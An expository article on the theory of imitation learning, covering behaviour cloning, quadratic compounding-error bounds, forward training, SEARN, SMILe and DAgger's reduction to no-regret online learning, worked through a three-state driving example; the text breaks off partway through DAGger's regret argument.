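# Finite-sample imitation learning: behaviour cloning, compounding errors and the reductions of Ross and colleagues

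## Learning a policy from recorded demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by copying an expert, such as a driver, a person steering a robot arm by remote control, or another program. The learner gets a record of what the expert observed and did, but no score for its own behaviour. Engineers use the method when a task is easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

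Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It uses supervised learning to fit a function that predicts the expert's action from each recorded situation. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, credit the name to Bain and Sammut, who used it in 1996. Theorists study how well the fitted function performs once it is in control, given a finite number of demonstrations. This is harder to work out than performance in ordinary supervised learning, because the learner's actions affect which situations it meets next.

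Behaviour cloning was in use before it had that name, and most accounts trace it to 1988, when Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a neural network for road following at Carnegie Mellon University. The network had one hidden layer of 29 units. It took in a 30-by-32 camera image and a coarse laser range image, and selected one of 45 steering curvatures. Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 artificial road images rather than on a human's driving, pairing each image with the curvature that would bring the vehicle to the road centre seven metres ahead. On new artificial images it came within two units of the correct curvature about 90% of the time, and it drove a converted van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. Pomerleau planned to train the network on a human driver later, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also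 need examples of returning to the centre after a mistake.

### A driving task with three states

We can define the terms with a much smaller driving task. The car is always in one of three states: the centre of the lane, the edge, or the ditch. At each step the driver either holds the wheel straight or turns it. A turn at the edge is always back towards the centre.

| State | If the driver holds | If the driver turns | Reward for the step |
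|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Centre | Edge | 1 |
| Edge | Ditch | Centre | 0 |
| Ditch | Ditch | Ditch | 0 |

An episode starts in the centre and has a horizon of H = 10 decisions. The table's middle columns give the transitions, which in general are probabilities P_h(s' | s, a) of reaching state s' after action a in state s. A Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, consists of states, actions, transitions, rewards and a horizon.

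A policy π gives the probability π_h(a | s) of each action in each state at step h. If it ignores the step number, it is stationary. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, s_1, a_1, …, s_H, a_H, and the policy's value is its expected total reward:

J(π) = E^π [ Σ_h r(s_h, a_h) ]

The expert policy, π^E, is a careful driver who holds in the centre and turns at the edge. It stays in the centre throughout and earns 10, the most any policy can earn. These rewards are dense because the total can grow with H. A single point for finishing on the road would be a sparse reward, because the total would stay below a constant however long the drive.

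### Fitting the expert's actions

The learner has n recorded trajectories, with s_h^i and a_h^i for the state and action at step h of trajectory i. It returns a policy π̂ from some set Π of candidates. The most direct objective, the 0-1 loss, counts disagreements with the expert:

π̂ = argmin over π in Π of (1/nH) Σ_i Σ_h 1[ π_h(s_h^i) ≠ a_h^i ]

Most practical systems minimise the log loss instead, which depends on the probability that the policy gave to the action the expert took:

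π̂ = argmin over π in Π of Σ_i Σ_h −log π_h(a_h^i | s_h^i)

Log loss and 0-1 loss can rank policies differently. Suppose one clone holds in the centre with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.6. If each takes its likelier action, both agree with the careful driver at every step and have a 0-1 loss of zero. Their log losses on one ten-step demonstration are 0.10 and 5.1. The difference matters more when the expert's behaviour varies. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that, in a problem with few states and no restriction on the policy, minimising log loss means reproducing the expert's observed action frequencies in every recorded state. If an erratic driver turned on three of ten visits to the edge, the log-loss clone turns there with probability 0.3, while the 0-1 clone always holds and ends in the ditch.

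Log loss also has a statistical reading, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, make the basis of their analysis. The probability that policy π produces a given trajectory τ is

P^π(τ) = P_0(s_1) · ∏_h π_h(a_h | s_h) · ∏_h P_h(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h)

where P_0 is the distribution of starting states. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and only the terms log π_h(a_h | s_h) depend on the policy. The starting state and the transitions contribute a constant. So the policy with the smallest log loss is the one that makes the recorded trajectories most probable, which is the definition of maximum likelihood. The learner can find it without knowing anything about how the car responds to the wheel.

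Language models fit the same description. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. Foster and colleagues observe that the standard next-token training objective is therefore behaviour cloning with log loss, with the writers of the training text as the expert.

### Policy classes and the logarithm of their size

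The set Π, called the policy class, might contain all linear rules, or every policy that one neural network can represent. The problem is realizable if Π contains π^E and misspecified otherwise. A bigger network does not always remove misspecification. If the learner's camera cannot distinguish the centre from the edge, no function of the image can hold at one and turn at the other. *RAIL* (2026), which studies teachers that observe more than their students, finds that the lowest achievable imitation loss stays above zero whenever such look-alike states occur with positive probability.

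Bounds on the error of behaviour cloning nearly always contain log|Π|, the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. A short argument shows why. Suppose Π is finite and contains a deterministic expert, and the learner returns any policy that agrees with every recorded action. Call a policy bad if, in the states that the expert visits, it disagrees with the expert on more than a fraction ε of steps on average. Such a policy must disagree at least once on more than a fraction ε of the expert's trajectories. The chance that it matches all n independent demonstrations is therefore at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are no more than |Π| bad policies, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |Π| e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ gives

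ε = log(|Π|/δ) / n

Each further demonstration reduces, by a constant factor, the probability that a policy with a high error rate still agrees with all the data, so doubling the size of the class requires only a fixed number of extra demonstrations. In effect, log|Π| measures how many free choices the learner has to make. The driving task has 2³ = 8 deterministic stationary policies, and log 8 is about 2.1. If the learner may choose a separate rule at each of the ten steps, there are 8^10 policies, more than a billion, but the logarithm is only ten times larger. With 100 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the error rate is guaranteed to be at most about 5% for stationary policies and 24% for policies with a separate rule at each step. Most neural policies resemble the stationary case because they use the same parameters to choose the action at every step, which is called parameter sharing. For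 infinite classes, Foster and colleagues replace |Π| with a covering number, roughly the number of policies needed to approximate all the others.

The bound's denominator is n rather than nH because steps within one trajectory depend on each other, so ten steps may hold little more information than one. The term ε measures error only in states that the expert visits. For stochastic experts, maximum likelihood gives a similar guarantee in terms of the Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions.

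### What it means to recover the optimal policy

"Recovering the optimal policy" can mean that the learner identifies the expert's action in every state, that it earns as much reward as the expert, or that it earns as much as the best possible policy, π^opt. Identifying every action guarantees the expert's reward, but a learner can earn that reward without doing so. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire imagine an expert who picks at random, in every state, between two equally good optimal actions. A deterministic clone disagrees with that expert at least half the time, so it has a high classification error, but it can still be optimal.

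Matching the expert's reward is also a different achievement from matching the best reward. Adding and subtracting J(π^E) separates them:

J(π^opt) − J(π̂) = [J(π^opt) − J(π^E)] + [J(π^E) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the expert's shortfall from optimal, and the second is the imitation gap. Suppose the expert is a driver who weaves, turning both in the centre and at the edge, and so alternates between the two states and earns 5 of a possible 10 points. The demonstrations include both actions, so a clone can copy them without error. Such a clone has an imitation gap of zero but still falls 5 points short of optimal, because the expert does.

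More demonstrations from the same expert can shrink only the imitation gap, and can reduce it to zero only if the policy class is rich enough. The gap can be negative, since a clone that failed to copy the weaver's turn in the centre would earn 10, but there is no reason to expect a method designed to copy the expert to make errors that raise its reward. Foster and colleagues therefore treat the expert as an arbitrary policy and measure the learner against it. Syed and Schapire, by contrast, remark that if the expert is not close to optimal, one should question the choice of expert.

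To do better than the demonstrator, a learner needs further information, which can be a reward signal or an assumption about how demonstrators go wrong. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) takes the second approach, modelling each demonstrator's skill as varying from state to state. It proves that, under conditions on this model, a learner can recover the optimal policy from suboptimal demonstrators where plain cloning fails. The result depends heavily on the skill model being correct.

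### States the expert never visits

The careful driver never leaves the centre, so every demonstration is the pair "centre, hold" repeated ten times. Of the eight deterministic stationary policies, four hold in the centre, and all four fit the data perfectly. They differ only at the edge and in the ditch, where there are no data, so even unlimited demonstrations from this driver would not distinguish them. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) shows that in a realizable problem the exact minimiser of expected log loss equals the expert's policy only on histories that the demonstrations reach, apart from a set of probability zero.

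Whether this reduces the learner's reward depends on which states it visits. The action in the ditch never matters, because no action gets the car out. The action at the edge doesn't matter either if the clone always holds in the centre, since it then earns the full 10 points without reaching the edge. But suppose the fitted policy gives turning in the centre a probability of 0.01, as a network trained with log loss easily might. It earns 9.91 on average if it happens to turn back at the edge, but 9.56 if it happens to hold there, because its first turn in the centre then leads to the ditch. Both versions have the same log loss on the demonstrations, yet over 100 steps their imitation gaps are about 1 and 37 points. This growth is called compounding error, and Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that it can be quadratic in the horizon.

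Rare states cause a related problem, but here more demonstrations help. Suppose a gust pushes the car from the centre to the edge one time in a hundred, even when the driver holds. The expert then occasionally visits the edge and shows what to do there. With 20 demonstrations, the chance that none includes the edge is about one in six. With 100, it is roughly one in 8,500. If a clone trained without any edge examples holds at the edge, it loses about 0.35 points relative to the expert, even if its behaviour in the centre is perfect.

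Pomerleau met the same difficulty on real roads. In the 1991 follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he trained ALVINN on a human driver's steering and noted that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to recover. He therefore shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and adjusted the steering label to match. After training on about five minutes of driving, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour. However, the corrections for the shifted images came from Pomerleau's calculations, not from the driver. In the three-state task, this amounts to writing in the edge action by hand, which is possible only when the designer already knows the correct action.

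The other way to fill the gap is to ask the expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the two settings. In offline imitation, the learner receives n expert trajectories and must output a policy with no further interaction. In each round of interactive imitation (called online in the paper), the learner runs its current policy, records the states it reaches, and queries the expert for an action at each of them. If the learner drifts to the edge in just one round, it learns from the query that the careful driver would turn there.

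Interaction also changes what the learner can optimise. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) write the offline objective as a loss averaged over the states the expert visits, and the objective they want as the same loss averaged over the states the learner visits. Offline data sample only the expert's states. If an expert is available to answer queries, the learner can get data from the states it visits itself, but Foster and colleagues note that this is costly or infeasible in many applications.

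## The quadratic error bound and the first remedies, 2006–2010

Suppose a test on fresh demonstrations shows that a clone nearly always picks the expert's action in the states the expert visits. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how much reward such a clone can lose once it is in control. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the clone's 0-1 error on the expert's states, averaged over the H steps of an episode. Then

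J(π^E) − J(π̂) ≤ H²ε

One factor of H is easy to account for, since a policy that errs on a fraction ε of its steps makes Hε errors per episode. The other factor reflects the damage a single error can do, because it may spoil every step that follows. (Ross and Bagnell work with costs instead of rewards, which only reverses the signs.)

We can prove the bound by imagining the expert and the clone driving identical cars. The cars start in the same state, and chance events affect both in the same way as long as the drivers choose the same actions, so the cars stay together until the drivers first disagree. Up to that step the clone has met only states that the expert also met, so the probability that the first disagreement comes at step h is at most ε_h, the clone's error on the expert's states at that step. Adding over all steps, the probability of any disagreement is at most ε_1 + … + ε_H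 = Hε. Both drivers earn the same reward unless they disagree, in which case the clone loses at most H, the maximum total reward for an episode. The expected loss is therefore at most Hε × H.

No policy can lose more than H, so the bound is useful only when ε is below 1/H. With a horizon of 100, it gives no guarantee for a clone that agrees with the expert 99% of the time. Rajaraman and colleagues include the cap on loss by writing the bound as min{H, εH²}.

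### What an error rate of one in a thousand can cost

Take H = 100 and ε = 0.001, for which the bound allows a loss of 10 points out of 100. In the driving task, consider a clone that turns in the centre with probability 0.001 at each step and holds at the edge. Its first wrong turn takes the car to the edge and then into the ditch, where it earns nothing more. Rajaraman and colleagues give the general sum for a learner that is completely lost after its first mistake:

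Σ_h ε(1 − ε)^(h−1) · (H − h + 1)

Each term multiplies the probability that the first mistake comes at step h by the number of steps from step h to the end. The sum is 4.9 for these numbers. The loss in the driving task is slightly smaller, at 4.8 points, because the car still earns its point for the step on which it turns.

Both figures are about half the bound. At a constant error rate, any first mistake comes on average about halfway through the episode, when half the reward has already been earned. A clone can do worse with the same average error if it makes all its errors at the start. Suppose it turns at the first step with probability 0.1, always holds in the centre after that, and holds at the edge. Its error on the expert's states is 0.1 at the first step and zero at the other 99, an average of 0.001, but it loses 9.9 points on average. Ross and Bagnell's example has the same form.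 As Ross and colleagues restate it, the learner's cost is (1 − εH) times the expert's cost plus H²ε. This is the expected cost of a learner that, with probability Hε, incurs the maximum cost at every step and otherwise incurs the expert's cost. If the expert's cost is zero, the loss equals the bound exactly.

Matti Kääriäinen had found the same quadratic growth in 2006 when labelling the items of a sequence from left to right, using the previous label as an input. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) explain in *Search-based Structured Prediction* that this is difficult because the previous label is always correct during training but is the program's own guess in use.

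A sequence whose labels alternate between 0 and 1 is enough to derive Kääriäinen's formula. The correct rule is to write the opposite of the previous label, and we can suppose the program misapplies this rule with probability ε at each item. One slip puts it out of step with the true sequence. It then gets every label wrong, even while applying the rule correctly, until another slip puts it back in step. It is therefore wrong at item h exactly when it has slipped an odd number of times, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^h)/2. Adding these probabilities over H items gives the expected number of mistakes:

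H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001 this comes to 4.7 expected mistakes, slightly fewer than the 4.9 of the learner that never recovers, because here a second error corrects the first. Doubling the length of the sequence to 200 raises the number to 17.7, nearly four times as many. The growth slows only when Hε is large, and the program then gets about half the labels wrong, as it would by guessing at random. Daumé and colleagues give H/2 as an approximation for small ε or large H, but a small ε does not justify it. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, H/2 gives 50 mistakes instead of 4.7.

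### The sense in which the bound is tight

Ross and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning that for a given error rate ε, there are problems in which some policy with that error loses an amount of order H²ε. No one can therefore prove a bound with slower growth from ε alone. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) states this more precisely as the existence of a decision process in which the worst-case ratio of the expected imitation gap to the 0-1 loss is at least of order H². The paper notes that this left open whether the gap must grow quadratically for every learner.

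The examples above assume a policy with error ε without explaining why a learner would choose it. In the driving task, a learner that picks the deterministic policy with the lowest 0-1 loss will hold in the centre after one demonstration and earn the full reward. Ross and Bagnell's example is also weak evidence about learning, because cloning solves it from a single trajectory.

Tightness in ε therefore does not settle how the gap depends on n, the number of demonstrations. The counting argument for finite policy classes gave an error of at most log(|Π|/δ)/n, and substituting this into the quadratic bound gives

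J(π^E) − J(π̂) ≤ H² log(|Π|/δ) / n

This bound is valid, but it combines two worst cases that need not occur together. For the eight deterministic policies of the driving task, with H = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 51,000 demonstrations to guarantee a loss of at most one point, although one is enough for this task.

### Experts who vary their actions

Syed and Schapire analysed behaviour cloning at the same time as Ross and Bagnell but derived bounds that look quite different. They allow the expert to be stochastic, whereas Ross and Bagnell assume a deterministic one. They also fit a separate classifier for each time step. For a fixed step h, the n recorded pairs (s_h, a_h) come from different trajectories and so are independent, as standard classification theory requires. Their error condition therefore requires that, at every step, a deterministic clone disagree with the expert's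 action with probability at most ε.

The table gives the bounds for rewards of at most 1 per step, where Δ = J(π^opt) − J(π^E) is the expert's shortfall from optimal. Ross and Bagnell proved the bound in the top row, and Syed and Schapire proved the other two.

| Expert | Bound on the imitation gap | Value for H = 100, ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | H²ε | 0.01 |
| Any, including stochastic | 2H²√ε | 20 |
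| Any, with shortfall Δ | 4H³ε + Δ | 4 + Δ |

Halving the loss under the square-root bound requires a fourfold reduction in classification error, but only a twofold reduction under the linear bound. Syed and Schapire conclude that near-optimal experts are easier to imitate, in that fewer demonstrations are enough. If Δ is negligible, this advantage survives the extra factor of H in their linear bound, because both bounds fall below the trivial value of H only when ε is less than 1/(4H²), and the linear bound is smaller for any such ε. At ε = 0.001, however, the square-root bound is 632 points and the linear bound is 4,000 for an episode worth 100, so neither guarantees anything.

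The square root comes from a trade-off in the proof. For a threshold c, a state counts as clear if the expert takes the clone's action there with probability at least 1 − c. Because the clone disagrees with the expert at most a fraction ε of the time, at most a fraction ε/c of the expert's states are unclear. Syed and Schapire show that the clear states contribute at most cH² to the loss and the unclear ones at most (ε/c)H². The total is smallest when c = √ε, which gives 2H²√ε. A deterministic expert takes the clone's action with probability 0 or 1, so clear states contribute nothing. One of Syed and Schapire's lemmas then gives H²ε, which matches Ross and Bagnell's bound. The requirement that the error be small at every step also makes no difference, because the proof adds up the errors and a small average would be enough.

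The square root is also avoidable when the expert is stochastic. The two-car argument still works if the expert draws each action at random, provided that ε measures how often the clone's action differs from the one the expert draws. The cars stay together for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − Hε, so the gap is at most H²ε. Rajaraman and colleagues obtain an equivalent result for total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the clone's and the expert's action probabilities differ by ε in this distance, the loss is at most of order H²ε. For a deterministic clone, this distance equals the 0-1 error.

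A linear bound therefore does not require a near-optimal expert, and comparing Syed and Schapire's two bounds does not alone show that good experts need fewer demonstrations. None of the bounds in the table is useful for their expert who picks at random between equally good actions, because a deterministic clone of that expert has too high a 0-1 error.

### Measuring the cost of one wrong action

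Syed and Schapire remark that Ross and Bagnell tried to improve the dependence on the horizon, in a framework that required somewhat more than passive observation of the expert. The learner must also have a low error on the states it visits itself. Whether this helps depends on how much a single wrong action worsens performance when the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

Let Q_h(s, a) be the expected reward from step h onwards if the driver takes action a in state s and the expert makes every later decision. The recovery cost μ is the largest possible value of

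Q_h(s, π^E(s)) − Q_h(s, a)

over all steps h, all actions a and all states s that the learner can reach at step h. Now let ε be the learner's 0-1 error averaged over its own states. Ross and colleagues, generalising Ross and Bagnell's result slightly, prove that

J(π^E) − J(π̂) ≤ μHε

The proof goes from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Let π^(h) be the policy in which the learner drives for the first h steps and then hands the wheel to the expert. Then π^(0) is the expert and π^(H) is the learner. We can write the gap between them as a sum of small changes, in which all the intermediate terms cancel:

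J(π^E) − J(π̂) = Σ_h [ J(π^(h−1)) − J(π^(h)) ]

The policies π^(h−1) and π^(h) both follow the learner before step h and the expert after it, so they differ only in which of the two chooses the action at step h. Each term is therefore the expected difference in Q_h between the expert's action and the learner's, over the states the learner reaches at step h. This difference is zero when the two actions are the same and at most μ otherwise, so the term is at most μ times the probability of a disagreement at step h. These probabilities sum to Hε, which gives the bound.

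If a kerb replaces the ditch in the driving task, a car that holds at the edge stays there. Any wrong action then loses at most one point before the expert has the car back in the centre, so μ = 1. A learner with an error of 0.001 on its own states over 100 steps can therefore lose at most 0.1 points. A clone that turns in the centre with probability 0.001 but always turns back at the edge loses just under that amount.

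The two bounds use different error rates, so comparing H²ε with μHε at the same ε can be misleading. For example, the clone that turns in the centre with probability 0.001 and holds at the edge gets stuck at the edge of the kerbed road and loses 4.8 points, just as it did with the ditch. Its error is 0.001 on the expert's states but 0.049 on its own, because it disagrees with the expert at every step once it reaches the edge. With an ε of 0.049, μHε is 4.9.

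With the original ditch, the same clone also shows why low error on the learner's own states is not always enough. Suppose it copies the expert in the ditch, where the action makes no difference. Its error on its own states is then only about 0.002, but it still loses 4.8 points. Holding at the edge can lose up to 98 points that the expert cannot recover, so μ = 98 and the bound μHε limits the loss to about 19 points. This is weaker than the bound H²ε, which uses the error on the expert's states and limits the loss to 10 points.

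Ross and colleagues describe two situations in which μ stays constant as the horizon grows. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, as when a program labels a sequence, one wrong action adds one unit of cost and μ is at most 1. μ is also constant if the expert can recover within a few steps. They formalise this condition by how quickly the expert's behaviour erases the effect of its starting state. If that effect shrinks by a factor of e^(−δ) per step, μ is of order 1/(1 − e^(−δ)), the sum of a geometric series. For δ = 0.1 the sum is about 10, whatever the length of the episode. If mistakes are irreversible, however, μ can be of order H, and the bound is then no better than the quadratic one.

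### Forward training

To use the recovery bound, a learner needs low error on its own states, but those states depend on the policy it has not yet learned. Ross and Bagnell's forward training algorithm avoids this circularity by learning a separate policy for each time step, in order:

1. Collect starting states, ask the expert for an action in each, and train π̂_1 to predict those actions.
2. Run π̂_1 for one step, ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and train π̂_2 on the answers.
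3. At each later step h, run π̂_1, …, π̂_(h−1) in sequence, query the expert in the resulting states, and train π̂_h.
4. After H rounds, return the whole sequence of policies.

The algorithm trains π̂_h after the earlier policies are fixed, so the training states have the same distribution as the states where π̂_h will be used. The average error over the H training problems is therefore the ε in the bound μHε.

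The kerbed road shows how this corrects a mistake. Suppose π̂_1 turns in the centre with probability 0.001 and the learner makes 1,000 runs per round. On average, one car in the second round is at the edge, where the expert says to turn, but there is a better than one-in-three chance that no car is there. If π̂_2 then holds at the edge for lack of data, cars that get there in later rounds will stay, and others will join them. Each round is therefore more likely than the last to include a car at the edge, until one does and the expert supplies the missing action.

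This guarantee requires a large amount of interaction. With 1,000 runs per round and a horizon of 100, the learner makes 100,000 runs and takes about five million steps, but obtains only 1,000 expert labels for each policy. The policies do not share data, so each must learn from its own labels how to hold the car in the centre. The algorithm also cannot return a complete policy until it has finished all H rounds. Ross and colleagues consider it impractical when the horizon is long or undefined, which rules out most real applications.

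### SEARN and SMILe

Ross and Bagnell's other algorithm, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), trains a policy that does not depend on the time step. They modelled it on SEARN, which Daumé and colleagues developed for structured prediction, which means predicting outputs with many interdependent parts, such as a part-of-speech tag for every word in a sentence. SEARN builds an output one decision at a time, so, as in driving, earlier decisions affect the inputs to later ones.

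SEARN starts from an initial policy that uses the correct answers in the training data to choose good decisions. This policy plays the expert's part, and it is unavailable on new inputs because they come without answers. Each iteration of SEARN then has four steps:

1. Run the current policy on every training example and record the states it passes through.
2. In each state, try every possible action, let the current policy finish the output, and record how much worse the result is than the best alternative.
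3. Train a classifier to choose actions with low recorded cost.
4. Form a new policy that uses this classifier with probability β at each decision and the previous policy otherwise.

The initial policy's share shrinks with every iteration. Once it is small, SEARN removes it and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

Daumé and colleagues show that a single iteration can do only limited harm. Let ℓ be the new classifier's average cost per decision, and c_max the expected cost of the worst possible output. On any given output, the new classifier may make none of the H decisions, exactly one, or several. If it makes none, nothing changes. If it makes one, the old policy makes all the others, which is exactly the situation in which SEARN measured the training costs, so the expected increase is ℓ. If it makes several, the measured costs no longer apply and the proof assumes the worst.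 The probability of several is at most ½β²H², so the loss increases by at most

βHℓ + ½β²H²c_max

A small β makes the second term negligible compared with the first. Repeating the argument with β = 1/H³ for 2H³ ln H iterations, Daumé and colleagues find that the final policy's loss exceeds the initial policy's by at most

2Hℓ_avg ln H + (1 + ln H)c_max/H

where ℓ_avg is the average of ℓ over all the iterations. Apart from the logarithm, the main term grows linearly with the horizon. No recovery cost appears, because ℓ already measures the consequences of each action. For H = 100, however, the theorem calls for about nine million iterations. Daumé and colleagues describe these settings as pessimistic, since they allow for a new classifier that always disagrees with the old policy, and in practice they choose β and the stopping point using held-out data.

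SMILe keeps the gradual replacement but trains on the expert's actions instead of on costs, so it does not have to try out every alternative action. It begins with a policy π_0 that always asks the expert what to do and does it. At iteration i, it runs the current mixture π_(i−1), trains a new policy π̂_i to imitate the expert in the states that the mixture visits, and updates the mixture:

π_i = π_(i−1) + α(1 − α)^(i−1) · (π̂_i − π_0)

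Before this update, the expert makes a fraction (1 − α)^(i−1) of the decisions. The new policy takes over a fraction α of that share, and the earlier learned policies keep theirs. In SEARN, a new classifier instead takes a fraction β from every component of the mixture, so the most recent classifier has the greatest weight. In SMILe, the greatest weight belongs to the first learned policy, which was trained only on states that the expert reached.

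After N iterations, the expert's share is (1 − α)^N. SMILe can stop at any point by removing this share and rescaling the rest:

π̃_N = (π_N − (1 − α)^N π_0) / (1 − (1 − α)^N)

The resulting policy no longer needs the expert. Ross and colleagues report that with α of order 1/H² and N of order H² log H, the loss is nearly linear in H and ε for some classes of problem. With constants of one and H = 100, the first learned policy initially makes one decision in 10,000, or about one every hundred episodes. The expert's share falls to 1% after about 46,000 iterations. That is far fewer than SEARN's nine million, but too many for a human expert who must answer queries in each iteration.

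Ross and Bagnell tested their approach on two video games. The expert was a human in the racing game Super Tux Kart and a near-optimal planning program in Mario Bros. They report better performance than with standard supervised training. SMILe still returns a random mixture, which may switch between learned policies from one step to the next. Ross and colleagues point out that some of these policies are worse than others and that the resulting controller may be unstable. Their 2011 algorithm, DAgger, trains a single deterministic policy instead.

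## DAgger and the reduction to no-regret online learning, 2011

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in place of forward training and SMILe. DAgger trains a single policy on the actions the expert would choose in states that the learner's earlier attempts reached.

### The algorithm

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂_1 from Π.
2. In round i, form the mixed policy π_i = β_i π^E + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At each step it lets the expert act with probability β_i and the learner act otherwise.
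3. Run π_i for m episodes of H steps.
4. Ask the expert for an action in every state that these episodes visited.
5. Add the resulting state-action pairs to D, keeping those from earlier rounds.
6. Train π̂_(i+1) on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, return whichever of the learned policies does best in validation.

The expert labels every visited state with the action it would take, whether the expert or the learner chose the action there. If the learner turned while in the centre of the lane, the dataset records that the expert would have held course. DAgger fits one policy to all the data collected so far, whereas SMILe switches at random among its earlier policies.

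Ross and colleagues typically set β_1 = 1, so the expert drives throughout round 1 and π̂_2 is an ordinary behaviour clone. In the simplest version, β_i is zero from round 2 onwards and the learner does all the driving. Setting β_i = p^(i−1) instead, for some p below 1, hands over control gradually. This can help because the first few policies are trained on little data and may spend much of an episode in states that a better policy would never reach. An expert who makes some of the decisions can keep the car out of those states. The proof requires only that the average of β_1, …, β_N go to zero as N grows.

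### Two rounds on the driving task

Take the original road with the ditch, a horizon of 10, and 100 episodes per round. In round 1 the careful driver has the wheel and never leaves the centre, so the dataset consists of 1,000 copies of "centre, hold". Suppose training on these produces the unlucky clone of the earlier example, which turns in the centre with probability 0.01 and holds at the edge. (DAgger's policies are deterministic, but the 0.01 can stand for the occasional camera image that the policy misreads.)

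In round 2 this clone drives, and about nine of the 100 cars reach the edge, where the expert's label is "turn". The clone holds instead, so nearly all of these cars go into the ditch. There the expert labels about 35 more states, in which the action makes no difference.

| State | Expert's label | Pairs after round 1 | Pairs after round 2 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Hold | 1,000 | 1,956 |
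| Edge | Turn | 0 | 9 |
| Ditch | Either | 0 | 35 |

A policy that holds at the edge now disagrees with nine labels, so a learner that minimises its training loss will turn there if its policy class allows it. Even if π̂_3 still turns in the centre with probability 0.01, its expected reward rises from 9.56 to 9.91.

The mixing weight also affects how many of the round's labels are useful. With β_2 = 0.5, the expert would make half of the decisions, and the 100 episodes would contain about four visits to the edge, where labels are useful, and nine steps in the ditch, where they are not. Both counts are lower than before, and the ditch count is much lower.

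### Online learning and regret

The example doesn't show that the process produces a good policy in general. Each new policy visits new states, and a policy that fits all the old data might still fail in them. To rule this out, Ross and colleagues used online learning, the study of learners that make decisions in sequence and see the loss for each decision only after making it.

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces the subject with a guessing game. In each of N rounds you guess a number x_i between 0 and 1, an opponent reveals a number y_i in the same range, and you pay (x_i − y_i)². If the opponent's numbers are erratic, every strategy pays a lot, so the total payment is a poor measure of skill. Regret compares it with the best that a fixed guess could have achieved:

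Regret = Σ_i (x_i − y_i)² − min over x of Σ_i (x − y_i)²

The second sum is the total loss from guessing the same number every time, when that number is chosen knowing the whole sequence. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret, the total regret divided by N, goes to zero or below as N grows.

One strategy for this game is Follow-the-Leader, which always makes the guess that would have done best in the rounds already played. Here that is the average of the numbers revealed so far. Its regret is at most 4 + 4 ln N. The proof compares you with a cheat who sees y_i before guessing and so makes in round i the guess that Follow-the-Leader makes only in round i + 1. The cheat's total loss is no more than that of the best fixed guess, so your regret is at most your total loss minus the cheat's. One new number moves the average of i numbers by an amount of order 1/i, so your loss in round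 i exceeds the cheat's by at most 4/i, and these differences sum to no more than 4 + 4 ln N. Over 1,000 rounds the average regret is at most 0.032. The bound holds however the opponent picks the numbers, even if, as Orabona notes, the opponent waits to see your guess.

Follow-the-Leader can also fail completely. Suppose the learner chooses x_i between −1 and 1 and incurs loss z_i·x_i, where z_1 = −0.5 and the later values alternate between 1 and −1, starting with 1. The running total of the z's alternates between −0.5 and 0.5, so from the second round on the learner alternates between 1 and −1, always matching the sign of that round's z_i. It therefore incurs a loss of 1 in every round after the first, while a fixed choice of 0 would have incurred no loss.

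The squared loss prevents such jumps because it is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as sharply as some fixed quadratic. The accumulated loss then has a well-defined minimum that one more round can move only slightly. For losses with curvature of at least 1 and slope of at most G, *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) bounds the regret of Follow-the-Leader by (G²/2)(1 + log N). If the losses lack this curvature, the learner can add a regularizer, a fixed penalty that keeps its choices stable. Lintang S. and Alfredo G. (2025), in *Follow the Regularized Leader (cont.)*, show that a learner spreading its weight over K options in this way has regret of order √(N log K). Its average regret falls like 1/√N, which is slower than the log N/N rate for strongly convex losses.

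### Why low regret produces a good policy

In DAgger, each round of data collection is one round of the online game, and the learner's choice is a policy. The loss for round i is the imitation loss on the states that policy i visits:

ℓ_i(π) = E over states s visited by π_i of [ ℓ(s, π) ]

Here ℓ(s, π) measures how far π disagrees with the expert in state s. We can score any policy on ℓ_i, but π_i alone determines which states count. Training on the aggregated dataset selects the policy with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far,

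π̂_(i+1) = argmin over π in Π of Σ_(j≤i) ℓ_j(π)

and this is Follow-the-Leader.

Suppose for the moment that the learner does all the driving, so that π_i = π̂_i. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, and let γ_N bound the average regret:

ε_N = min over π in Π of (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π)

(1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π̂_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N

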